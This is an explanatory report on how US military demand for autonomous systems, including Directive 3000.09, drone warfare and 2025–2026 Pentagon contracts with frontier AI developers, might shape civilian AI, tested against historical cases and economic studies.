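# How military demand for autonomy affects frontier and civilian AI

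## What the military asks of autonomous systems, and what would count as spillover

Military autonomy is the use of machines that carry out part of a military task without a person directing each step. Guided missiles have had some autonomy for decades. In the 2020s, the software used for military autonomy began to overlap with commercial software: image recognition, navigation, and the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Armed forces now buy from some of the same suppliers as banks and hospitals, so military requirements could in principle change what those customers get. Spillover is a change in civilian AI that, without military demand, would not have happened or would have happened later or differently. Spin-on is the opposite flow, in which the military adopts technology first built for civilian markets.

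The overlap is closest at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) engaged four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to prototype agents (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026). An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little or no instruction between steps. Its designers have to decide which actions need human authorization, meaning a person's approval before the system acts. Designers of an office agent may have to decide this about payments, and designers of an autonomous weapon have to decide it about firing.

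### Too little time, or no link

Two military requirements press against human authorization, for different reasons.

The first is speed. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so a ship's crew that detects one ten kilometres away has roughly half a minute to recognise it, choose a response and fire. If a dozen arrive together, the crew has the same half-minute for all of them. A pace too fast for a person to review each step is commonly called machine speed. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) already allows for this. It lets a weapon that picks and engages its own targets skip the department's special senior review if the weapon defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", aims only at objects, not people, and has an operator who can stop it.

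The other requirement is disconnected operation, which means running a system with no link to its operator, its developer or the internet. The clearest example is the war in Ukraine, where electronic jamming can block a drone's satellite navigation and cut the radio link to its pilot. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how Ukrainian startups responded with terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone flying toward its pilot's chosen target if the link fails. One firm sells such a module for $300. Steckler also cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise.

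Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. A growing number in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which keeps the pilot in control despite jamming but physically tethers the drone. According to Steckler, every unmanned system in that war still needs at least one human pilot. Terminal guidance moves the pilot's authorization to before the link breaks, and the pilot cannot withdraw it afterwards.

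These two requirements also call for different kinds of software. A jammed drone needs software small enough to run on board, and smaller software performs worse. Steckler puts the loss at roughly 30 percent for the best object-detection models. Models that reason in language are too slow on a drone for combat. Frontier models have instead met the demand for speed at headquarters. Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, long relied on image recognition. By one intelligence official's account, this raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The number of targets the military can process is a poor guide to the number it attacks, however. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

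### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. The directive's definitions correspond to three roles a person can play in a machine's actions, and each role has a counterpart in ordinary office software.

| The person's part | Category in the directive | In a weapon | In office software |
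|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Semi-autonomous | A drone flies on to the vehicle its pilot picked out | An agent prepares a payment and waits for a click |
| Can interrupt | Operator-supervised autonomous | A ship's defences fire at incoming missiles while an operator watches | An agent works through a task while its user can press stop |
| Only sets limits beforehand | Autonomous, with no supervision | A weapon searches a given area for a given kind of target and attacks it | An agent runs overnight with a spending cap and a list of permitted tools |

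The table simplifies the lines between the categories. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, so a single approval can cover several strikes. It is not allowed to engage every tank of a certain model, because a class of objects is not a specific group. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

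The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", but the rest of the text shows that a person need not approve each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it sets out how such a weapon can be approved. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they choose where, when and against what to use the weapon.

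People who worked on the policy confirm this reading. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, treats the supposed requirement for a "human in the loop" as a myth and favors dropping talk of loops altogether. It considers the myth especially harmful because it deters the armed services from building weapons that the rules allow. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the same point before the 2023 revision. Its *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that department policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

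The directive's requirements are mostly about procedure and testing. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Every system must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. A weapon whose link is down cannot obtain that input, so it must break off.

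The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. On its face, it therefore excludes a language model that helps analysts rank targets, along with nearly everything else the Pentagon might buy from a frontier developer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and that software which fuses sensor data and chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system.

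The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. No update was publicly known by early December, though the department may have issued one without announcing it.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised related guidance, its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reported the revision in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes present practice as "human in the loop" and foresees a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the table's terms, people would go from approving each action to being able to interrupt. The text adds that the pace of future war may call for completely autonomous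 systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine's passage is about the future and the official was describing current practice, which the directive does not oblige the department to keep.

There is little evidence on how closely projects follow the department's softer rules, and it is mixed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did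 not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter, because a policy that does not require approval of each strike relies heavily on testing beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

### How large the demand is

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", a little over 1 percent of a total defence budget of about $1 trillion. As Toh and Ayoub caution, this figure is a poor measure of AI spending. It includes airframes, hulls and remotely piloted drones as well as software, and excludes AI used in intelligence analysis, maintenance and administration. It is also a request, not an amount Congress approved.

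The plans for the following year are much bigger. The Pentagon intends to spend nearly $55 billion on its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over an earlier drive to mass-produce cheap drones, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, citing the trade outlet Breaking Defense. As of mid-October 2026, Congress had not approved the fiscal 2027 defence budget or the separate request that part of the administration's plans depended on.

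Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force in a January 2026 strategy memo, and on 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo dated 30 November gives planners until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to reach an initial working capability.

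The command is still a proposal, and sources disagree about how it can be created. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorization in statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* is more specific, pointing to a law under which the president can create one and notify Congress within 60 days, and citing Space Command in 2019 as a precedent. Even then, the commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate committee has also drafted a similar command. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats take over the congressional defence committees on 3 January 2027, which is four days before the deadline for the nomination.

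Most of this money and organisation goes to hardware. The Army ordered its own autonomous systems command the day after Hegseth's speech. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists its priorities for fiscal 2028, which include artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and machines that clear minefields. None of these has an obvious civilian counterpart. General-purpose AI has a peripheral role. In a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to direct drone swarms, one successful team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions a machine can read.

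### Three tests for spillover

Large military demand and a change in civilian AI can occur together without one causing the other. Three tests help tell spillover from coincidence.

The origin test is whether the requirement started on the military side. The best evidence is a dated document, such as a call for proposals or a contract clause, that comes before the civilian version. This is worth checking because much of what looks military in AI is spin-on, meaning civilian technology adopted by the military. Official policy encourages spin-on. NSPM-11 instructs national security agencies to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies", and Hegseth, announcing the new command, credited "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" with spreading cheap precision weapons, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and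 drone capabilities*.

The path test is met if something traceable, such as code, a trained model, a contract clause, or a team, moved from the military requirement to a civilian product or rule. Similar wording on both sides is not enough, because generals and software executives often borrow each other's phrases. The test can miss real paths because intelligence-related spending on AI can be classified in part or in full, and the armed forces' inventories of AI systems are secret.

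The counterfactual test is whether commercial demand would have produced the same result anyway. It is the hardest test to settle because we can't observe what would have happened without military demand. It helps to check whether companies with no defence customers built the same thing at about the same time, and whether commercial buyers were already asking for it. The test also covers when a feature appeared and what form it took. If companies would have built the feature two years later without military demand, that demand still made a modest difference.

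The drones in Ukraine show how the tests work. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia Jetson processors, small computers that run AI on the device itself. The military need for on-board computing is real, but the chips came from a commercial product line, so this is spin-on, the movement of civilian technology into military use. American weapons had terminal guidance decades before the present wave of AI, which satisfies the origin test, but Steckler's account doesn't connect those weapons to a civilian product. A case would meet all three tests if, for example, a frontier developer loosened a model's rules to satisfy a defence contract, shipped the same model to the public, and had no commercial customer who wanted the change.

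## What earlier defense demand did to civilian technology

Older cases of military demand are easier to judge than current ones because there are decades of evidence on what civilian industry did with the technology. Numerically controlled machine tools in the 1950s and integrated circuits in the 1960s both depended on government buyers at first, but they turned out differently. Economists have also measured how military and police funding affects what companies do afterwards.

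Most of the economic work measures the amount of innovation, such as how much companies spend on research or how many patents and products they produce. Spillover into civilian AI is mostly a question of direction, meaning which of several workable designs companies choose to build. For example, Pentagon money would change the direction if it led a developer to build agents that ask for approval less often, rather than just increasing the amount by putting twice as many people to work on agents.

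### Numerically controlled machine tools

After the Second World War, engineers tried two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. General Electric's method, record-playback, dates from 1946–47. The machine recorded the movements as a machinist made the first part by hand, then repeated them. The other method, numerical control, converts a mathematical description of the part into commands for the cutting tool. A programmer can write those commands in an office without touching the machine.

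In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that numerical control beat rival methods of automating machine tools for reasons other than technical and economic merit. Engineers developed it in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the US Air Force, not cost-conscious manufacturers, created the market for it. In a related essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble reports that the military spent $62 million on development alone from 1949 to 1959, while the Air Force and MIT worked on the technology. The resulting machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

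Noble explains the choice partly by power in the factory. In 1946, General Electric had the largest strike in its history, over the replacement of machinists with less-skilled workers. Its managers saw record-playback's continued need for machinists as a defect. Numerical control could move decisions from the shop floor to the office, and the Air Force advertised it on those terms. A blog post, *Your Tax Dollars at Work* (2013), quotes Noble's description of a promotional film the Air Force made for top managers of metalworking firms in the mid-1960s. In the film, a manager at an oak desk sketches a part and barks "Orders to the plant!" into a microphone, and his words turn into computer commands.

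If Noble is right, numerical control passes the origin and path tests, because the Air Force wanted it first and the technique went from MIT into general industrial use. The counterfactual test is harder to apply. Noble judged the rejected methods "equally promising", but industry dropped them so early that nobody knows how good they would have become. Numerical control also has a technical advantage unrelated to labour relations. A program can cut any shape that someone can describe mathematically, while a recording can reproduce only movements that a machinist can make. Some civilian manufacturers would probably have wanted that capability once computers were cheap enough.

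Noble's critics mostly attacked his account of what numerical control did to workers. In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, the journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, praised its careful history of how the machines came into use, but was far less persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses and "deskills" workers. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, objected that Noble had studied the wrong factories, because large aerospace plants had fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most of the machines were in small job shops, where Kuttner thought they made the work more skilled.

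Kuttner conceded that the aerospace plants had separated programming from cutting. That suggests civilian industry adopted the technology without adopting all the working arrangements used with it in military production. Similarly, a company might adopt AI agents first built for a military customer but set its own rules about which actions need a person's approval.

### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. In 1962 it was a new and expensive component with almost no civilian buyers. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) credits NASA and the Air Force with moving it into large-scale production. NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

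The sales figures compiled by History of Computer Communications show how quickly the market changed. The column for other buyers gives the difference between the two columns before it.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | To the federal government | To other buyers | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
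| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military's share of 1964 integrated circuit sales at about 65 percent, with almost all of the rest going to industry. FedTech repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60 percent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s, which would make the military a secondary customer, since Apollo was a civilian programme and its purchases were federal but not military. The dollar figures don't support this claim. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computers used 200,000 circuits at $20–30 each, or $4–6 million in total. Electronics World reported that the contractor for Minuteman's guidance system bought $16 million worth in 1965 alone, about a fifth of all shipments in the table for that year.

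Military research money also attracted private money. Robert Noyce ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, one of the main suppliers. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that an initial $2 million from the government had led to about $100 million of research spending, most of it by companies. Noyce was selling to the military, so he had a stake in the estimate, and it doesn't show how much the companies would have spent without the government money.

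Government orders very likely made cheap integrated circuits available some years earlier, which counts as spillover. There is less evidence that they changed the technology's direction for long. Between 1965 and 1968, federal purchases doubled while sales to everyone else rose ninefold, so manufacturers had growing reason to design for commercial customers. The early government orders were also for things that civilian buyers would later want. Each Apollo computer used about 4,000 copies of one simple logic circuit that would suit almost any digital computer. The Minuteman contract was more specialised and required 22 custom designs.

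The contrast with machine tools suggests that the effect of military demand depends on its timing and on how closely military and civilian needs match. The Air Force backed numerical control before there was much of a commercial market to favour a rival, and the choice was between two different ways of organising work. With integrated circuits, military and civilian buyers wanted broadly the same component, and the civilian market overtook the government within five years. General-purpose AI already had a large commercial market when the Pentagon engaged the frontier developers in 2025, and much of what the Pentagon buys from them was developed first for civilian use. In that respect it looks more like integrated circuits in 1968 than in 1962. Narrower fields could still be at the earlier stage. One candidate is automated software repair, for which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has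 run competitions.

### Defence research budgets and private research

An old objection to military research is that it displaces private research, since an engineer who is working on a missile can't work on anything else. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on 26 industries in 26 countries between 1987 and 2009. They estimated how privately funded research and development (R&D) in each industry responds to government funding of companies' R&D the year before. In simplified form, the equation is:

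ln(private R&D in year *t*) = *α* × ln(government-funded R&D in year *t* − 1) + controls

A negative *α* would mean that government money displaces private research, and a positive *α* would mean that it attracts more. The controls remove lasting differences between industries in different countries and shocks that hit an industry in every country at once.

A plain correlation could still mislead, because governments may fund industries that are already booming or prop up ones in decline. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked only at changes in government funding that they could predict from the national defence research budget. They multiplied each country's total budget by each industry's expected share, which they estimated from American and French spending patterns. When the budget rises, aerospace funding rises a lot and textile funding barely changes. The budget depends mostly on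 wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, so it is unlikely to rise just because one industry has good prospects.

Their preferred estimate of *α* is 0.518, so 10 percent more government funding leads to about 5 percent more private research the next year. For American aerospace in 2002, they calculate that $3.0 billion of defence R&D led to a further $1.9 billion of private R&D. In a second dataset, on French firms from 1980 to 2015, government funding also increased private R&D. The effect on the wider economy is much smaller. They estimate that the one-third rise in American defence R&D after the September 2001 attacks added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

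This is good evidence against the idea that defence research simply uses up scarce engineers. It provides little evidence about civilian technology, though, because privately funded research can still have a military purpose. For example, the money an aircraft maker spends preparing a bid for the next fighter counts as private R&D.

The effect also appears to come from research funding rather than military purchases in general. Moretti and colleagues repeated the analysis with non-R&D defence purchases and with military wages, and neither predicted private research. However, they cite a 2013 study by Mirko Draca that linked growth in American procurement contracts to more patents and R&D. The distinction between research funding and purchasing matters for AI because the Pentagon both funds prototypes and buys finished software as an ordinary customer.

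### Air Force grants with and without a specification

A military funder can tell companies what to build or ask what technology they can offer. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in an Air Force programme that gives small companies research awards. Rathje worked for the Air Force. The programme's usual competitions named a specific product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

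The study compares companies that narrowly won Air Force awards with companies that narrowly lost, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the money available determines how many proposals win. Companies just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar, so if the winners do better afterwards, the award is the likely reason. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the programme.

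Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a regular Pentagon contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning an award for a specified product had no positive effect on any of these, even though the first-stage award was worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an open one. If anything, it made companies less likely to patent. Its one apparent benefit was a better chance of winning another award from the same programme. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the gap between the two kinds of award is more certain than the size of either effect.

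The design gives strong evidence about the effect of winning within each type of competition. The comparison between types is weaker because companies chose which to enter, and those in the open competitions were more often in places such as Silicon Valley. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a specified competition before an open one. Winning an open award also brought these companies more Pentagon contracts and more original patents, though the gain in venture capital was no longer statistically clear after controlling for company characteristics. Even among the specified competitions, the vaguer ones led to more patents. Differences between applicants therefore probably don't explain the whole gap.

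This result suggests a limit on the military's influence over the direction of civilian technology. The Air Force had the most control over the design when it specified the product, but those awards had no measurable commercial benefit. The awards that helped companies commercially let them continue with what they were already building. A military customer can speed up a technology in this way without changing it much. Open awards might still draw a company towards military work, since applying involves finding a military use for its product and the main prize is a larger contract.

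The study's outcomes can't separate these possibilities, because venture capital and patents are imperfect signs of civilian use. For example, Anduril, which makes high-tech military equipment, won its first US government contract through the open programme in 2019 and went on to win at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Venture capital for a company like Anduril would count as commercial innovation in the study.

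### Police data in China

Governments can also supply data, which a company may be able to reuse for other customers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied this in the Chinese facial-recognition industry in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. The customers were police forces and other public security agencies, not the armed forces, so the study is only indirect evidence about military demand. It is still relevant because it follows AI companies from government contracts to commercial products.

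A company that installs facial recognition for a police force may get access to huge amounts of video from street cameras. It can train an algorithm to follow a person from one camera to another, then adapt that algorithm to follow shoppers around a store. A police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, so Beraja and colleagues had to separate the effect of the data from the effects of these other advantages.

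They did so by comparing data-rich police contracts with data-poor ones. A contract counted as data-rich if it came from a local area with more high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident than the median. The method, called triple differences, compares each company's software releases before and after its first police contract, then compares that change between companies with the two kinds of contract. Both groups had won a police contract, so the general benefits of having one should largely cancel out.

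Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial software products than a data-poor one, an increase of 20 percent over the pre-contract level. It also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 52 percent. Firms with each type of contract had been on similar paths beforehand, and the result barely changed when the researchers controlled for the contract's value and the area's wealth.

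The data has two weaknesses. The researchers had no record of what video each company received, so they used the number of cameras as a proxy. They also used software to sort products into commercial, government and general categories from short descriptions, and the software was right about 72 percent of the time.

The study comes closest of the three to measuring direction. Government products increased proportionally more than commercial ones, so the companies' output shifted somewhat towards the state even as their commercial work grew. The study can't show whether the commercial products themselves were different. It counts software for tracking shoppers as one product, whether or not the government contract made that software more like police software. An earlier working paper of the same title included a theoretical model of directed technical change, which deals with how companies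 choose which technologies to develop, but the journal article leaves the model out.

Whether this mechanism applies to military AI depends on whether a company can reuse what it gets from military contracts. Classified images or intelligence reports may be useless for civilian products if the supplier can't take them, or anything trained on them, out of a secure network. Lessons about how to build and run the software are harder to confine. There is some sign of this in the Chinese data, where companies with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and managing data, but that did not explain most of the increase in their commercial AI products.

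To measure direction in frontier AI, a researcher would need different data. They would have to record how products behave, such as whether an agent asks before it spends money, and compare developers with and without military contracts over time. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, and the Pentagon engaged four of them at about the same time, which leaves almost none to compare them with. For now, the dated documents used in the origin test are better evidence.

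## Defense contracts with frontier developers since 2024

Frontier developers first began supplying the American military in late 2024, mostly through its existing contractors. In summer 2025 the Pentagon hired four of them directly to build prototypes. In 2026 it arranged to put their models on its classified networks, along with products from several other firms.

| Date | Companies | What they agreed to supply | Published value |
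|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta | Permission for US national security users to run its Llama models | None |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon | Claude for intelligence and defence agencies | None |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, Anduril | AI for defending against drones | None |
| June–July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Prototype agents | Up to $200 million each |
| May 2026 | Eight companies, without Anthropic | AI on classified networks | None |

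### The first partnerships

Anyone can download Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and run it on their own computers. Meta's terms forbade military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. The same week, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company approved for classified work. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon came to use Anthropic's technology so widely because of this link to Palantir.

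OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril was closer to combat. They planned to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones, and to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats. The training plan resembles the Chinese police contracts, where companies reused government data in commercial software, but OpenAI and Anduril described using the data only for drone defence.

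### Four agreements to build agents

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed contracts with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. CDAO (2025) said the contracts were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" and called its approach "commercial-first". The contracts therefore started as spin-on, the military use of technology first developed for civilian markets. Nine months before signing, for example, Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

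Each deal is an other transaction agreement, a contract for prototypes that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, these agreements attract companies because everything is negotiable, including who owns the data and intellectual property, and because a successful prototype can go straight into production without another competition. A small prototype deal can therefore give a company a head start on a much larger order.

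The public knows about the work mainly from more than 400 pages of contract documents, obtained through a lawsuit and described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. Later amendments added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon asked for agents that seek human approval less often than commercial ones do.

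Under all four agreements, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, what they expect future models to do and how the department should adopt them. In return, they can receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans. One stated purpose of these briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies", which suggests the Pentagon hoped to influence what the companies build. The contracts also mention refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

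The contracts also allow the Pentagon to give the companies benchmark datasets, which are collections of test tasks for scoring a model. These are probably the most direct route from the contracts to civilian products. A developer typically tries many changes to a model and keeps those that improve its test scores. If a developer included military tasks when it tested a general release, the Pentagon would have a small influence on the model everyone uses. If it used them only for a separate government version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov models, the influence would probably stay there. The Intercept's account doesn't establish that any company received a dataset or used one in training, so the evidence falls short of the path test.

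Company staff also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models and to hold tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which participants talk through a simulated situation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest because the companies assess their own products. She worries about companies influencing the military, while this report is mainly about influence in the other direction.

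A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for the company's engineers to work inside military organisations, including combatant commands, and help staff use its system. Engineers could apply lessons from that work to OpenAI's commercial products or bring commercial methods to the military, and either would be hard to trace. The Intercept also received two documents in which the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, though both parties say these were drafts and the final contract has no such provision.

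### The drone-swarm competition

In early 2026, press reports linked all four developers to the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition. The reports appear broadly right, but the companies had very different roles, and most details come from unnamed sources.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, launched the competition with two other military organisations on 13 January and accepted entries until 25 January. DIU offered up to $100 million, which it expected to divide among several winners (DIU, 2026). Teams had to build an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch input into instructions for many vehicles. They had to complete each round to reach the next, and successful teams could move directly to follow-on contracts.

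DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, names SpaceX and xAI as entrants in a $100 million Pentagon drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

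OpenAI took part in a US drone swarm trial through two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), people familiar with the matter say OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or authorise targets.

Turning plain language into commands for other software is ordinary work for a commercial agent, so OpenAI's part looks like spin-on. The competition is better evidence of what the companies wanted. Three of the four reportedly submitted proposals for a share of $100 million, a small sum for Google or Anthropic, and Google withdrew after it had advanced. The prize money does not easily explain either the decision to enter or Google's withdrawal.

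### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). The first seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI.

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes all eight as frontier AI companies, but their businesses differ. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large cloud businesses. Nvidia is best known for chips, though its agreement covers Nemotron, a family of models for building agents, according to a source cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. Reflection is a startup that had not yet publicly released a model, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth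 (Warren, 2026).

The announcement also made the agreements sound newer and more final than some of them were. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that its agreement was a deal from earlier in the year, and a Pentagon official said some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts. The Pentagon did not say how much it was paying any of the companies.

The Pentagon published figures on how much its staff used AI. Warren quotes its claim that 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. These figures show that the Pentagon is a large user, even if it is a small source of revenue, but they don't cover what the agents did or how often a person approved their actions.

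### Ceilings, payments and revenue

The companies' announcements emphasised the $200 million ceilings, as in Google's *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and it may spend much less. Obligated money is the amount it has legally committed.

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each of the three July awards at $200 million, with $1,999,998, or 1 percent, obligated at the start. The notice names AIQ Phase LLC where the press announcement named xAI, so AIQ Phase is presumably the company xAI uses for the contract. OpenAI's June award had the same value and initial obligation. Together, the four agreements had ceilings of $800 million and initial obligations of about $8 million.

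Nine months later, OpenAI's obligated total was still $2.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal contract record last modified on 31 March 2026. The agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and its recorded potential value had risen by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase also show $2.0 million obligated, but those records date from August 2025, only a month after the awards.

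The federal government normally commits far less than the ceiling on its AI contracts, but the gap here is unusually wide. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports $7.2 billion in obligations across the government, about 8 percent of the potential value of $91.8 billion.

These records probably understate what the military spends on frontier models. They would not include money paid to Palantir for software that includes Claude, and the payments under the 2026 classified agreements are undisclosed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives a much larger figure of $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for nine AI companies' work with the Pentagon, but this covers all of their defence work, and some of the nine are listed because they own part of a company that won an award.

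The ceilings still give a generous estimate of what the prototype agreements might be worth. Anthropic describes its agreement as lasting two years, so the full amount would be $100 million a year. The table compares that amount with each company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), except for Alphabet, Google's parent company, where it uses actual 2025 revenue.

| Company and date | Annualized revenue | $100 million as a share |
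|---|---|---|
| xAI, third quarter of 2025 | about $0.43 billion | about 23% |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | over $5 billion | under 2% |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | about 0.15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion | under 0.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | under 0.25% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | over $400 billion | under 0.025% |

Anthropic and Alphabet reported their own 2025 figures, and xAI's is based on quarterly revenue of $107 million reported by Bloomberg. OpenAI's finance chief gave its 2025 figure, according to Sherwood News (2026). The Business Times (2026) reported OpenAI's 2026 figure, and Reuters (2026) attributed Anthropic's 2026 figure to a single source. The Pentagon expected the July work to take one year, according to its notice. If it spent the full ceiling in that time, all the shares would double.

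Even the full contract ceiling is too small a share of revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to justify redesigning products their other customers use. The money obligated so far is only $2 million, which OpenAI earned in less than an hour at its 2025 revenue rate.

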